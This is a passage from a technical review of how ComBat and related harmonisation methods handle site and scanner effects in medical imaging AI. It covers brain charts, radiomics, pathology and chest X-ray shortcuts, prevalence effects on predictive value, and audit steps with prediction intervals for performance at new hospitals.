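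The local sample also has to be varied. Corrections estimated from people within 10 or 20 years of one another in age often failed at other ages, and the errors levelled off only when the sample's ages spanned 40 years or more. Adjusting an all-male site to an all-female reference gave large errors even when sex was included as a covariate.

Girard, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-ComBAT*, go further and give each clinic its own curve of measurement against age. This drops the assumption, which none of the variants described earlier relaxes, that covariates have the same effect at every site. A small clinic can't determine a whole curve, so the method pulls the clinic's curve towards the reference curve. It treats the spread in a similar way:

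local variance used = (*n* × variance in the clinic's scans + ν × variance at the reference site) / (*n* + ν)

Here *n* is the number of local scans and ν is usually 5, so the reference counts as five extra scans. In the earlier ComBat example, the prior for the scale counted as 74. Ordinary ComBat takes its prior from other features at the same site. This method takes it from the same feature at the reference site, so it can adjust a single measurement on its own.

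Girard and colleagues estimated the correction from 5 to 30 healthy people at one American site and applied it to 89 others from that site. Their method brought these people's data closer to the reference than ComBat did. They did not test whether a diagnostic model then worked better.

### Calibrating a depression classifier on local volunteers

In *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI*, Nakano, Takamura and colleagues (2020) trained a diagnostic model on functional scans from four sites in Hiroshima, each with equal numbers of patients and controls. When they left out one person at a time, accuracy was 73.3%. When they left out one site at a time, it was 50% at three sites and 63% at the fourth. At each of the three sites with 50% accuracy, the model put everyone in the same class.

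Nakano and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on site rather than on signs of depression. But site did not help predict the diagnosis in these data, because the patient and control groups were the same size at every site. Even if the model had learned real signs of illness, a shift that moved everyone at a new site to the same side of the cut-off would give the same result. A second classifier, trained only on patients with melancholic depression, a typical severe form, supports this explanation. Its accuracy also varied widely between left-out sites, but its AUCs were 0.66, 0.50, 0.82 and 0.79, so at some sites it ranked patients above controls reasonably well.

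A local sample can correct such a shift. At a fifth site with 15 patients and 47 controls, the researchers used some of the controls to estimate the site's effect, then tested the classifier on the patients and an equal number of the remaining controls. Accuracy was 54.7% for all patients and 71.9% for melancholic patients. The second figure is encouraging but comes from only 11 patients, so classifying one person differently would change it by almost five percentage points. The controls were also mostly men and averaged 24 years old, while the patients averaged 40. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but any remaining effect of either would change the accuracy.

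### Adding a site to a finished model

*ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* (Xin, Gardner and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in September 2025) shows how to adjust a new clinic's scans when hospitals can't share the original training data. ComBat-Predict standardises the new scans using the averages, covariate effects and σ saved from the original fit. It then estimates only the new site's shift and scale, with the usual shrinkage.

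Xin and colleagues used 64 ADNI sites with only 3 to 20 people each. They left out each site in turn and compared its adjusted cortical thicknesses with those from an ordinary ComBat fit to all 64 sites. The median difference was below 0.1 mm at all but two sites, and a version with linear age effects stayed within 0.04 mm at every site.

This shows that a clinic loses little by using a frozen model. It doesn't show that three scans are enough, because the ordinary ComBat fit used the same three scans. In the earlier shrinkage example, where the scanner read a region half a standard deviation too thick, ComBat subtracts 0.18 standard deviations with 20 scans and only 0.04 with three. With three scans, the frozen and ordinary versions would therefore agree closely even though both left nearly all of the error. Both versions also used each person's diagnosis as a covariate, which a clinic doesn't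 have for a new patient.

In a later experiment that was closer to clinical use, researchers built a brain chart from 12,396 healthy adults in 45 studies. Like a growth chart for children, it turns a measurement into a centile for the person's age and sex. They applied it to 300 people from 30 ADNI sites. Each site had at least three healthy controls, and the researchers estimated its correction from those controls alone. A classifier that used the centiles to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing reached an AUC of 0.85 with the correction and 0.77 without it.

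The gain may be partly artificial if the same controls were used to calibrate each site and to test the classifier, as the description suggests. Simply subtracting the mean of three people makes the variance of their own values a third smaller and everyone else's a third larger. A classifier could then identify controls by how close they are to the average, even if the disease had no effect. ComBat's shrinkage weakens this effect, and testing on controls not used for calibration would remove it.

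### Moving a brain chart to a new scanner

Many brain charts, also called normative models, include the site effect in the chart instead of adjusting the data beforehand. A new hospital recalibrates the chart with its own healthy controls, and each patient gets a score for how far they deviate from what is normal on that scanner.

*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues, 2026) measured how many controls this takes. A chart built only from one American cohort needed about 200 healthy people for a stable fit. A chart first built on 42,747 people from the UK Biobank needed as few as 50 local controls to perform comparably. The controls' ages also mattered. Charts built within the cohort performed worst when the sample had too many younger people, which is a particular risk in dementia research because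 young volunteers are easier to find than healthy people in their seventies.

Studies differ on how many scans are needed from a new site. *Estimating cortical thickness trajectories in children across different scanners using transfer learning* reports good performance with 25 scans per site, after training on 42,993 people. According to Xin and colleagues, an earlier chart of the whole lifespan needed more than 100. *Evidence for embracing normative modeling* (2023) extends the approach to functional scans, and its charts transferred to both patients and controls from new sites.

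### Correcting a single scan

*Neuroharmony* (Garcia-Dias, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2020) needs no local sample because it estimates the correction from general properties of an image that scanners affect, such as its sharpness and the contrast between grey and white matter. Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran ComBat on the volumes of 101 brain regions in 15,026 healthy people from 62 scanners. They then trained a random forest for each region to predict ComBat's correction from 68 image quality measures and the person's age, sex and original volumes. For a scan from a scanner that was not in the training data, the program calculates the quality measures and applies the predicted correction.

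The researchers tested it on 454 people from 16 scanners not used in training. In all but seven regions, their scans no longer differed significantly from the harmonised training data at *p* < 0.001. The exceptions included the lateral ventricles, which many brain diseases enlarge. The test was lenient because it pooled the 16 scanners, so opposite errors on different machines could cancel out. One UK Biobank scanner supplied 313 of the 454 people, and another UK Biobank scanner had been in the training data.

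The more serious doubt is whether Neuroharmony works on patients, on whom Garcia-Dias and colleagues had not tested it. Movement blurs a scan, so image quality depends on the person as well as the machine. If patients move more than controls, Neuroharmony will correct the two groups differently on the same scanner, which could hide signs of illness or create false ones. The program does warn users when a scan's properties fall outside the range of its training data. In ADNI, Xin and colleagues found that ComBat-Predict came closer than Neuroharmony to the results of ordinary ComBat, but ComBat-Predict had local scans to learn from. *combat based harmonization*, a catalogue of methods, lists BARTharm, a 2025 program that also uses image quality measures.

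### How many local scans are enough?

| Method | What the new hospital supplies | Number reported to work | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroharmony (Garcia-Dias and colleagues) | The patient's scan | 1 | Similar distributions in healthy people |
| ComBat-Predict (Xin and colleagues) | Scans with age, sex and diagnosis, or healthy controls | 3 | Ordinary ComBat with the same scans |
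| Pairwise-ComBat (Jodoin and colleagues) | Healthy people spanning 40 years of age | 16–32 | A known artificial bias |
| Adapted brain chart (Elleaume and colleagues) | Healthy people of the patients' ages | About 50 | A chart built from about 200 local people |

The numbers differ largely because the studies used different standards. The fourth column matters more than the third, and only Pairwise-ComBat was compared with a known correct answer.

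The number of healthy volunteers needed to estimate a scanner's shift depends on how much the illness changes the feature being measured. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 among healthy people, the average of *n* volunteers estimates the shift with a standard error of 1/√*n*. That is 0.58 with three people, 0.25 with 16, 0.18 with 32 and 0.10 with 100. An error of 0.18 does little harm if the illness changes the feature by one standard deviation, but it is about as large as the signal if the change is 0.2. Thirty volunteers may therefore be enough for a dementia model but too few for a depression model.

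### Clinics scan patients

All the methods that use healthy volunteers are hard to apply in practice. According to *Robust-ComBat*, clinics are usually unwilling to pay for scans of healthy people just to calibrate a correction. The scans they already have are of people whose doctors suspected something was wrong. Some of these people are healthy and some are ill, but the hospital often can't tell which, because the diagnosis comes later from a specialist elsewhere.

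If a clinic uses that mixture, the correction treats part of the illness's effect as a scanner effect. *Robust-ComBat* reports that Alzheimer's disease raises one diffusion measure, the free water in a small tract called the anterior commissure, by 1.02 standard deviations. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients have the disease and its scanner has no offset from the reference. The clinic's average is then 0.82 standard deviations above the reference average, and the correction subtracts that amount from every patient's measurement.

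| | Correct adjustment | Adjustment based on all the clinic's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, people with the disease | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Average value, healthy people | 0.00 | −0.82 |
| Patients above a cut-off of 0.51 | 69% | 38% |
| Healthy people below it | 69% | 91% |

The model now misses most of the patients. The AUC at this clinic stays the same, so you could not see the problem from the AUC alone. Jodoin and colleagues found the same effect in real scans from one ADNI site. When they estimated the correction from everyone, the people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment moved into the normal range.

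*Robust-ComBat* uses a small neural network to filter out patients before estimating the correction. The network takes 430 diffusion measurements per person, each expressed relative to the other people at the same site, and estimates the probability that the person is an outlier. ComBat then estimates the shift and scale from the remaining people and applies the correction to everyone. The researchers tested this on the 240 simulated sites described earlier, to which they had added known scanner effects. The table gives the average error, in standard deviations, in the worst tenth of cases.

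| Share of patients | Correction from everyone | Correction after filtering | Correction from healthy people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The filter removed most of the extra error when patients were common but made little difference when they were rare. Simpler rules, such as discarding values more than three standard deviations from the average, worked less well because illness often shifts many measurements slightly without moving any of them far. The filter needed at least 30 scans to be reliable. The benefit was smaller at real sites. For mean diffusivity, a measure of how freely water moves, the distance between healthy people at the new site and those at the reference fell from 0.26 to 0.030 with an unfiltered correction and to 0.020 with the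 filter.

This solution is somewhat circular because the filter is a classifier that has to recognise patients from their scans before the scans are corrected. Its training data covered the same six conditions as the simulated sites, including Alzheimer's disease, brain injury and schizophrenia, and it may miss diseases that were not in that data. It also works only with the exact measurements used in its training. The researchers have not yet tested whether the filter improves diagnosis.

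### What a score on harmonised data describes

When researchers adjust scans from a held-out site before testing a diagnostic model, they measure the performance of the model and the adjustment together. If the adjustment used scans of 30 healthy volunteers from that site, the score applies to clinics that can do the same. Other clinics need the score on unadjusted scans, which may be much lower. If the adjustment used the test site's mixture of patients and controls, the score depends on that mixture. Research cohorts are often about half controls, so the same procedure could fail in a clinic where four in five people are ill.

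A fair test would copy what a clinic could do. The researchers would set aside a fixed number of people from the held-out site, estimate the correction from them, and score the model only on the others. Repeating this with no local scans, then 10, 30 and 100, would show how much calibration the model needs. They should report the proportions of patients and controls correctly classified at a cut-off chosen in advance, because these reveal a wrong shift and the AUC within a site does not. (This tests the correction; a clinic still has to check the diagnostic model itself on local patients.)

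The adjustment also has to be repeated as scanners change. Girard and colleagues list gradual scanner drift and software updates among the causes of site effects. The Cambridge study scanned roughly 700 people, but Girard and colleagues' reference dataset includes only the 441 healthy people scanned before an upgrade. Long studies treat a replaced machine as a new site. For example, *A 10-Year Longitudinal Study of Brain Cortical Thickness in People with First-Episode Psychosis* adapted its brain chart to three scanners in Oslo using healthy controls from each.

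A research team can make such corrections at the end of a study, when it has all the scans. But after a scanner upgrade, a clinic has to diagnose patients with a correction estimated for the old configuration until it has scanned a new sample. A network of 20 clinics with 30 volunteers each would need 600 scans at the start and 30 more every time a scanner changes. Gradual drift is harder to handle because no upgrade date prompts a new calibration, so a clinic would have to rescan volunteers at regular intervals to notice it.

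## Does the method carry over to other kinds of hospital data?

ComBat can correct any suitable table of measurements, but many medical AI systems read images directly and have no such table. The method needs features that mean the same thing for every patient, a record of which site or machine produced each measurement, and sites with comparable patients. Blood tests, as in Nieto and colleagues' intensive-care experiment, and tumour measurements meet the first condition. Microscope slides and chest X-rays don't meet it, although researchers have tried ComBat on the numbers that neural networks compute from images. Harmonising a model's inputs also can't remove differences between hospitals that are unrelated to measurement, such as how common an illness is among their patients.

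### Measurements of tumours

Radiomics turns a medical image into a table of numerical features. Someone outlines the tumour, and software calculates its shape, range of brightness and texture, meaning how brightness varies between neighbouring points. *Impact of ComBat harmonization on MRI radiomic-analysis of nasopharyngeal carcinoma* used 1,928 such features from two kinds of MRI scan.

The columns are comparable only if every hospital calculates them in the same way. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a 2026 review, reports that an international initiative has standardised 169 radiomic features, most of which different teams could reproduce. Scanner effects remain, however. *Evaluating consistency of radiomic features derived from CT images* explains that texture in CT depends on the reconstruction software and on settings such as the tube current.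 That study used a phantom, an object made for test scans. A phantom, like a travelling subject, can reveal differences between machines directly, but it can't be used to test whether a correction preserves signs of disease.

Grouping scans by hospital may be too coarse, because one hospital can use several machines and settings. *Risk stratification in neuroblastoma patients through machine learning* instead used Nested ComBat, a version that corrected for scanner maker and then magnet strength. The researchers then dropped features that still differed substantially. Dropping them may also discard signs of illness if patients differed between machines.

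Lack of overlap is a particular problem with tumours. If a cancer centre's patients have larger tumours than a general hospital's, ComBat removes this real difference in volume unless tumour stage is a covariate and the range of stages overlaps between the two hospitals.

ComBat is common in radiomics, but recent results don't show a consistent benefit. *Beyond Radiomics Alone*, a 2025 study of prostate cancer, tested its models on a separate collection of MRI scans. Its main score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged patients who are really ill across different cut-offs. The best model without ComBat scored 0.722, and two models with ComBat scored 0.714 and 0.676. The ComBat model that scored 0.714 had a higher F1 score than the uncorrected model (0.811 against 0.741). The models also differed in their classifiers and selected features, so these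 gaps don't isolate the effect of ComBat.

*Category-ComBat with distribution coefficient* (2026) found significant differences between scanners in 93 CT features. Ordinary ComBat aligned the averages for two manufacturers but made the features less useful for telling patients apart. The proposed variant removed the significant differences in 88 of the 93 features. As with brain scans, ordinary ComBat may have made the features less useful by removing either a shortcut or signs of disease.

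Descriptions of the correction also need careful reading. The nasopharyngeal study reports avoiding leakage by estimating every ComBat parameter from one hospital's 3-tesla scans, without using any of the 286 scans from the second hospital's 1.5-tesla machine. Taken literally, this can't work, because calculating the shift between two scanners requires data from both.

### Microscope slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories differ in how they preserve, cut, stain and digitise the tissue. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied these differences in slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive with slides from many hospitals.

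A neural network identified which hospital had submitted a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so these characteristics explain little of the site signal. Adjusting the slides' colours to a common standard left the average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer.

Howard and colleagues then trained models to predict 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours, once with a mixed-site split and once with whole sites held out. An optimisation program assigned the sites to three groups with similar shares of patients with the characteristic, to reduce the imbalance between training and test sets that can distort held-out-site tests. Holding out sites lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. The models could predict 56 of the characteristics with a mixed-site split, but could no longer predict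 20 of those when sites were held out.

| Target | AUC, mixed-site split | AUC, held-out-site split |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

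Results mostly changed little for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade. The shortcut mattered more when the tissue offered weaker clues, as with ancestry. Hospitals serve different populations, so a model can guess a patient's ancestry from the laboratory's staining.

Much larger networks have not solved the problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 pathology foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a diagnostic model labelled clearly cancerous tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues explain that these networks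 are trained on unlabelled images, using methods designed to capture any difference between the images, including technical ones.

### Chest X-rays

The best-known early example of a hospital shortcut is a pneumonia detector. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network could tell which X-rays came from Mount Sinai and which came from the NIH, with over 99.9% accuracy for each.

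A pneumonia model trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It worked about as well in Indiana as in the hospitals where it had trained. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because most of the patient–control pairs compared someone from Mount Sinai with someone from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same pooled test set.

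To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two institutions. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each institution varied. The values in the column for hospital alone can be calculated from the prevalences at the two institutions.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
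|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With greater imbalance, the models did better at the same institutions and generally worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern closely matches the two-hospital example.

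Shortcuts also existed within Mount Sinai. A network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used machines from another manufacturer. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. Holding out whole hospitals would prevent a model from benefiting from this shortcut during testing, but a correction that treated Mount Sinai as one site would leave the shortcut in the training data.

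Recent studies have found site signals in newer models and larger collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four widely used collections an X-ray came from, with an F1 score of 0.993. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier used foundation models' internal features to identify the scanner's maker with 86% accuracy, compared with 32% for always naming the most common maker. It identified the correct institution out of 37 for 47% of the X-rays, compared with 20% for always naming the most common institution.

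Rafferty and Rajan also tested diagnostic models across the collections. One network design trained on the NIH collection had an average AUC of 0.92 there and 0.52 on X-rays from Stanford. With cut-offs fixed in advance, its specificity (the share of people without a finding whom it correctly cleared) fell from 88% to 34%. The size of such drops is uncertain because different network designs gave very different results on the same data. Seven designs trained on X-rays from Boston had AUCs from 0.49 to 0.86 on X-rays from Spain.

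### Adjusting a network's internal features

ComBat can't sensibly correct the raw pixels of a chest X-ray, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in another. Brain researchers can first align scans to a template, but tumour slides have no standard layout to align to. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* makes the same point about batch corrections designed for tabular data.

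A network does, however, convert each image into a list of internal features, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, before it makes a prediction. These numbers form a table, and a researcher with access to the network can apply ComBat to them. What this achieves depends on the next step. Many networks end with a linear classifier, which applies weights **w** to the internal features **h**. Subtracting a site's shifts **γ** gives

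**w**·(**h** − **γ**) = **w**·**h** − **w**·**γ**

The last term is the same for everyone at that hospital, so if the classifier is already fixed, correcting the averages is equivalent to giving each hospital its own cut-off. This can help a hospital where everyone scores too high, but it can't improve the ranking of patients within a hospital. Correcting the spread as well, or retraining the classifier, can change the ranking. No correction at this stage can recover signs of illness that the network has discarded. ComBat also leaves correlations between features in place.

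*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) applied ComBat to a foundation model's features from four centres. The researchers estimated the correction from the training set and retrained a linear classifier on the corrected features. The AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.72. They suggest that the features were already robust to differences between centres. If so, ComBat must have removed signs of disease. Alternatively, the classifier may have been using differences between centres as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and ComBat removed them.

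*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) controlled the strength of the shortcut in pathology slides by varying the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. The association, measured by Cramér's *V*, ranged from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For hospitals A and B in the earlier example, *V* is 0.8. The test data had no such association, so a model that relied on the hospital would do badly. The experiment covered six foundation models, two ways of combining the small patches of a slide into one prediction, and four slide collections with two hospitals each.

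Balanced accuracy fell as *V* rose, and ComBat did not reliably prevent this. Averaged over the whole range of *V*, balanced accuracy was lower with ComBat in 34 of 48 combinations and higher in 14. The average change was −0.63 percentage points, but the effect differed greatly between collections. ComBat raised balanced accuracy in nine of 12 combinations on one set of lymph-node slides, by up to 7.8 points, and lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast cancers from TCGA, by up to 8.5 points.

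Carretero and colleagues say ComBat preserves biological variation but do not specify the covariates. If diagnosis was not one of them, simple centring would leave 1 − *V*² of the true difference between the classes in the training data, which is 75% at *V* = 0.5, 44% at *V* = 0.75 and nothing at *V* = 1. ComBat would therefore remove most of the illness signal where the shortcut is strongest.

Retraining the network itself looks more promising. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten pathology models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The models' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on a robustness index, which measures whether images with similar internal features share a tissue type or only a hospital. One model had grouped lymph-node images by hospital. After retraining, it grouped them by whether they contained cancer, although none of the five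 hospitals had contributed to the retraining. Average performance on a set of diagnostic and prognostic tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9% to 56.6%. The index measures only the features, so a diagnostic model trained on lopsided data might still use the remaining site signal.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends retraining on matched images, the pathology counterpart of travelling subjects. Matching is easier in pathology than in brain imaging because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several scanners. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) left the foundation model unchanged and penalised sensitivity to technical differences while training diagnostic models on 27,042 slides, which improved both robustness and accuracy. All these methods produce a new model, so their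 success is not evidence about a model already trained without them.

### Differences that harmonisation cannot repair

Suppose that two hospitals' images are perfectly comparable and a test works equally well at both. It detects 80% of ill people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of healthy people (its specificity). Its positive predictive value, the probability that someone with a positive result is ill, still depends on how common the illness is:

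positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Of 1,000 people tested | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 50 |
| Ill people with a positive result | 400 | 40 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 100 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 17% |

So a positive result that is usually right in a balanced research study is usually wrong in the second clinic. This difference does not show up in the AUC, sensitivity or specificity, because none of them depends on prevalence. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the jointly trained model had similar AUCs at Mount Sinai and in Indiana. With cut-offs chosen to detect about 95% of cases, 49% of positive results were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.3% in Indiana.

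The remedy is to adjust the model's output rather than its input. If ill people look the same at both hospitals, and healthy people do too, one can multiply the model's odds of illness by the prevalence odds at the new hospital divided by those at the original one. For example, a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If prevalence is 50% (odds of 1) at the original hospital and 5% (odds of 1/19) at the new one, the adjusted odds are 4/19, or a probability of 17%. ComBat can't make this adjustment, and by aligning the two hospitals' averages, it may even hide the fact that one has far fewer ill patients.

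Referral patterns can also change a test's sensitivity. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which doctors order for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Suppose test scores follow bell curves of the same width in ill and healthy people, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages gives 80% sensitivity and specificity. If another clinic's patients are less ill, and their average score is only half as far from the healthy average, sensitivity at the same cut-off falls to 50%. At a prevalence of 5%, only 12% of positive results would then be correct. Harmonisation would not help, because the scanner has measured everyone correctly and there is no measurement error to remove.

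Hospitals may also define the diagnosis differently. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than it used for the other two institutions, so the same image could be labelled differently depending on its source. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check labels that software had extracted from written reports, using 120 images from each of two public collections. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, and agreement for pneumonia ranged from 15% to 45%. The software often misread phrases that ruled out a disease. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on whether the label was right for about a fifth of the images, so better software would not settle every case.

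Signs of treatment can also mislead a model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, and a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It would then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Harmonisation would not remove the drain, because it is really in the picture. Even a test at new hospitals might not reveal this shortcut if doctors there also insert drains before most of the X-rays.

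Missing data can limit both the correction and the test. Indiana recorded sex for only 1,122 of its 3,807 X-rays, so ComBat could not preserve the effect of sex for the rest unless the missing values were estimated. In the colorectal slides that Howard and colleagues used, one organisation had supplied most of the patients with a known result for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. When they kept each site's patients together, one of the three groups contained more than three-quarters of the patients with a known result. Whether a result is missing can also help predict the diagnosis at a hospital where doctors order the test only when they suspect an illness, but not at one that tests everyone.

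## What should an audit establish before a model is used in a new clinic?

An audit should establish how badly a model might perform at a hospital whose data were not used to develop it, and whether it performs well enough at the hospital that wants to use it. Existing data from several hospitals can answer the first question, but the second requires data from local patients. Auditors should set a standard for both in advance, such as "detects at least 70% of cases and clears at least 80% of healthy people, without local calibration". The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers write the study protocol and analysis plan before the test and not adjust the model in response to the results.

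### Six steps, cheapest first

No regulator or reporting standard prescribes the following sequence. It combines recommendations from the studies described so far with those in the FDA's draft.

1. Count the patients and controls at each site, separately for the training and test data. Do the same for each scanner, and for the periods before and after any upgrade, because one hospital can contain a shortcut of its own. If most patients come from sites with few controls, a high mixed-site score is not evidence for the claim.
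2. Score a model that sees only the site label, using the same split as for the real model. Then add age, sex and anything else on record that does not come from the scan. If the diagnostic model doesn't clearly beat this baseline, its mixed-site score doesn't show that it learned any sign of the illness. It may still have learned some, as the ADHD model of Sen and colleagues had, so this result weakens the evidence without refuting the model.
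3. Compare a mixed-site split with a held-out-site split, and also score patients against controls within each site. Hold out whole sites when choosing the model's settings too. A held-out score near chance counts heavily against the claim. If the ranking within each held-out site is good but the cut-off is wrong, the claim may survive for clinics that can set their own cut-off.
4. Harmonise the data inside the training folds, without giving ComBat the diagnosis, and repeat the mixed-site test. Then shuffle the diagnoses within each site many times and run the whole procedure again. If the scores stay above chance on average, ComBat has left site differences that the model can use, and the harmonised score is unreliable. A fall in the real score after harmonisation counts against the claim only if the sites have similar shares of patients. Otherwise ComBat may have removed signs of illness.
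5. Apply the partial confounder test to predictions for people outside the training set. It counts against the model if predictions clearly differ between sites among people with the same diagnosis, and differences in severity do not explain this.
6. Run the model silently on consecutive patients at the new clinic, so that it produces results but no clinician sees them. If it misses the standard here, the clinic should not use it as it stands, however well it did in the earlier steps.

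A developer can carry out all six steps, but a hospital buying a finished product usually can't do the third and fourth because they require retraining the model. The hospital can still ask the maker for the table of patients and controls, calculate the site-only score from that table, and check whether the model's results differ between its own scanners.

In the silent test, whoever makes the final diagnosis must not know the model's answer, and the people the model cleared need a diagnosis as well, or its missed cases will not be found. The clinic also has to count the scans the software rejects. The FDA points out that a program can look more accurate by discarding difficult images as "low quality". Suppose 100 patients are ill, the software rejects 20 of their scans, and it detects the illness in 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 90% among the scans it accepted but 72% if the rejected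 scans count as misses.

A silent test can't show what doctors will do with the results. The FDA distinguishes a model's performance alone from that of the "human-AI team". For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software.

### Why an average is not enough

A model's average accuracy over a multi-hospital test set can differ greatly from its accuracy at a single hospital. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 test patients and seven others supply 100 each. If accuracy is 85% at the large hospital and 60% at each of the others, overall accuracy is about 75%, which is 15 points higher than at seven of the eight hospitals. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results separately for each clinical site and type of equipment.

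Giving every hospital equal weight solves only part of the problem, because a new hospital may still be worse than average. A random-effects model describes how much worse. It treats the hospitals in the test as a sample from a larger population of hospitals:

true AUC at hospital *j* = μ + *u*ⱼ

observed AUC at hospital *j* = true AUC at hospital *j* + *e*ⱼ

Here μ is the average over all such hospitals, and *u*ⱼ is hospital *j*'s true difference from that average, with standard deviation τ. The error from testing a limited number of people at hospital *j* is *e*ⱼ.

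We want a range that will probably contain the true AUC at a new hospital, which statisticians call a prediction interval. The new hospital's AUC can differ from the estimated average for two reasons: hospitals really differ (variance τ²), and the estimate of the average is itself uncertain (variance SE², the square of its standard error). The two are independent, so their variances add up:

prediction interval = estimated average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

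The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution because τ is also an estimate. The distribution conventionally has *k* − 2 degrees of freedom for *k* hospitals, so *t* is 2.45 for a 95% interval with eight hospitals.

Suppose that a model has an average AUC of 0.80 over eight held-out hospitals, with τ = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02. Then

0.80 ± 2.45 × √(0.05² + 0.02²) = 0.80 ± 0.13

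or about 0.67 to 0.93. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average is much narrower, at 0.75 to 0.85. It answers a different question, and a reader could easily take it as a promise that the next hospital will reach 0.75. According to the same model, about one new hospital in five would fall below 0.75, and about one in 18 below 0.70.

The τ in this calculation excludes testing error, which the standard deviation of the eight observed AUCs includes. The figures in the example correspond to about 140 patients and 140 controls per hospital. With samples of that size, the observed AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.057.

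The interval is valid only if the new clinic resembles the hospitals in the test. Results from eight university hospitals are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a small community hospital, and the FDA suggests including both kinds. The interval should also apply to the finished model. Testing by leaving out one site at a time means training a slightly different model for each site, so the result measures the training method more than any one product. It is better to fix the model first and then test it at hospitals that had no part in its development.

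### The logit scale, and the trouble with few hospitals

An AUC can't exceed 1, but the formula above doesn't take this into account. With four hospitals instead of eight, and otherwise similar data, it gives an upper limit of 1.05. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval for the logit,

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

which can take any value, and then convert the limits back. An AUC of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. Near that value, dividing by 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 converts a small difference in AUC into a difference in logits, so τ becomes 0.31 and the standard error 0.125. The interval runs from 0.56 to 2.21 in logits, or from 0.64 to 0.90 as an AUC. The lower limit matters most to a clinic, and it is three points lower than before.

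The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of hospitals, with the average, τ and the number of people per hospital unchanged.

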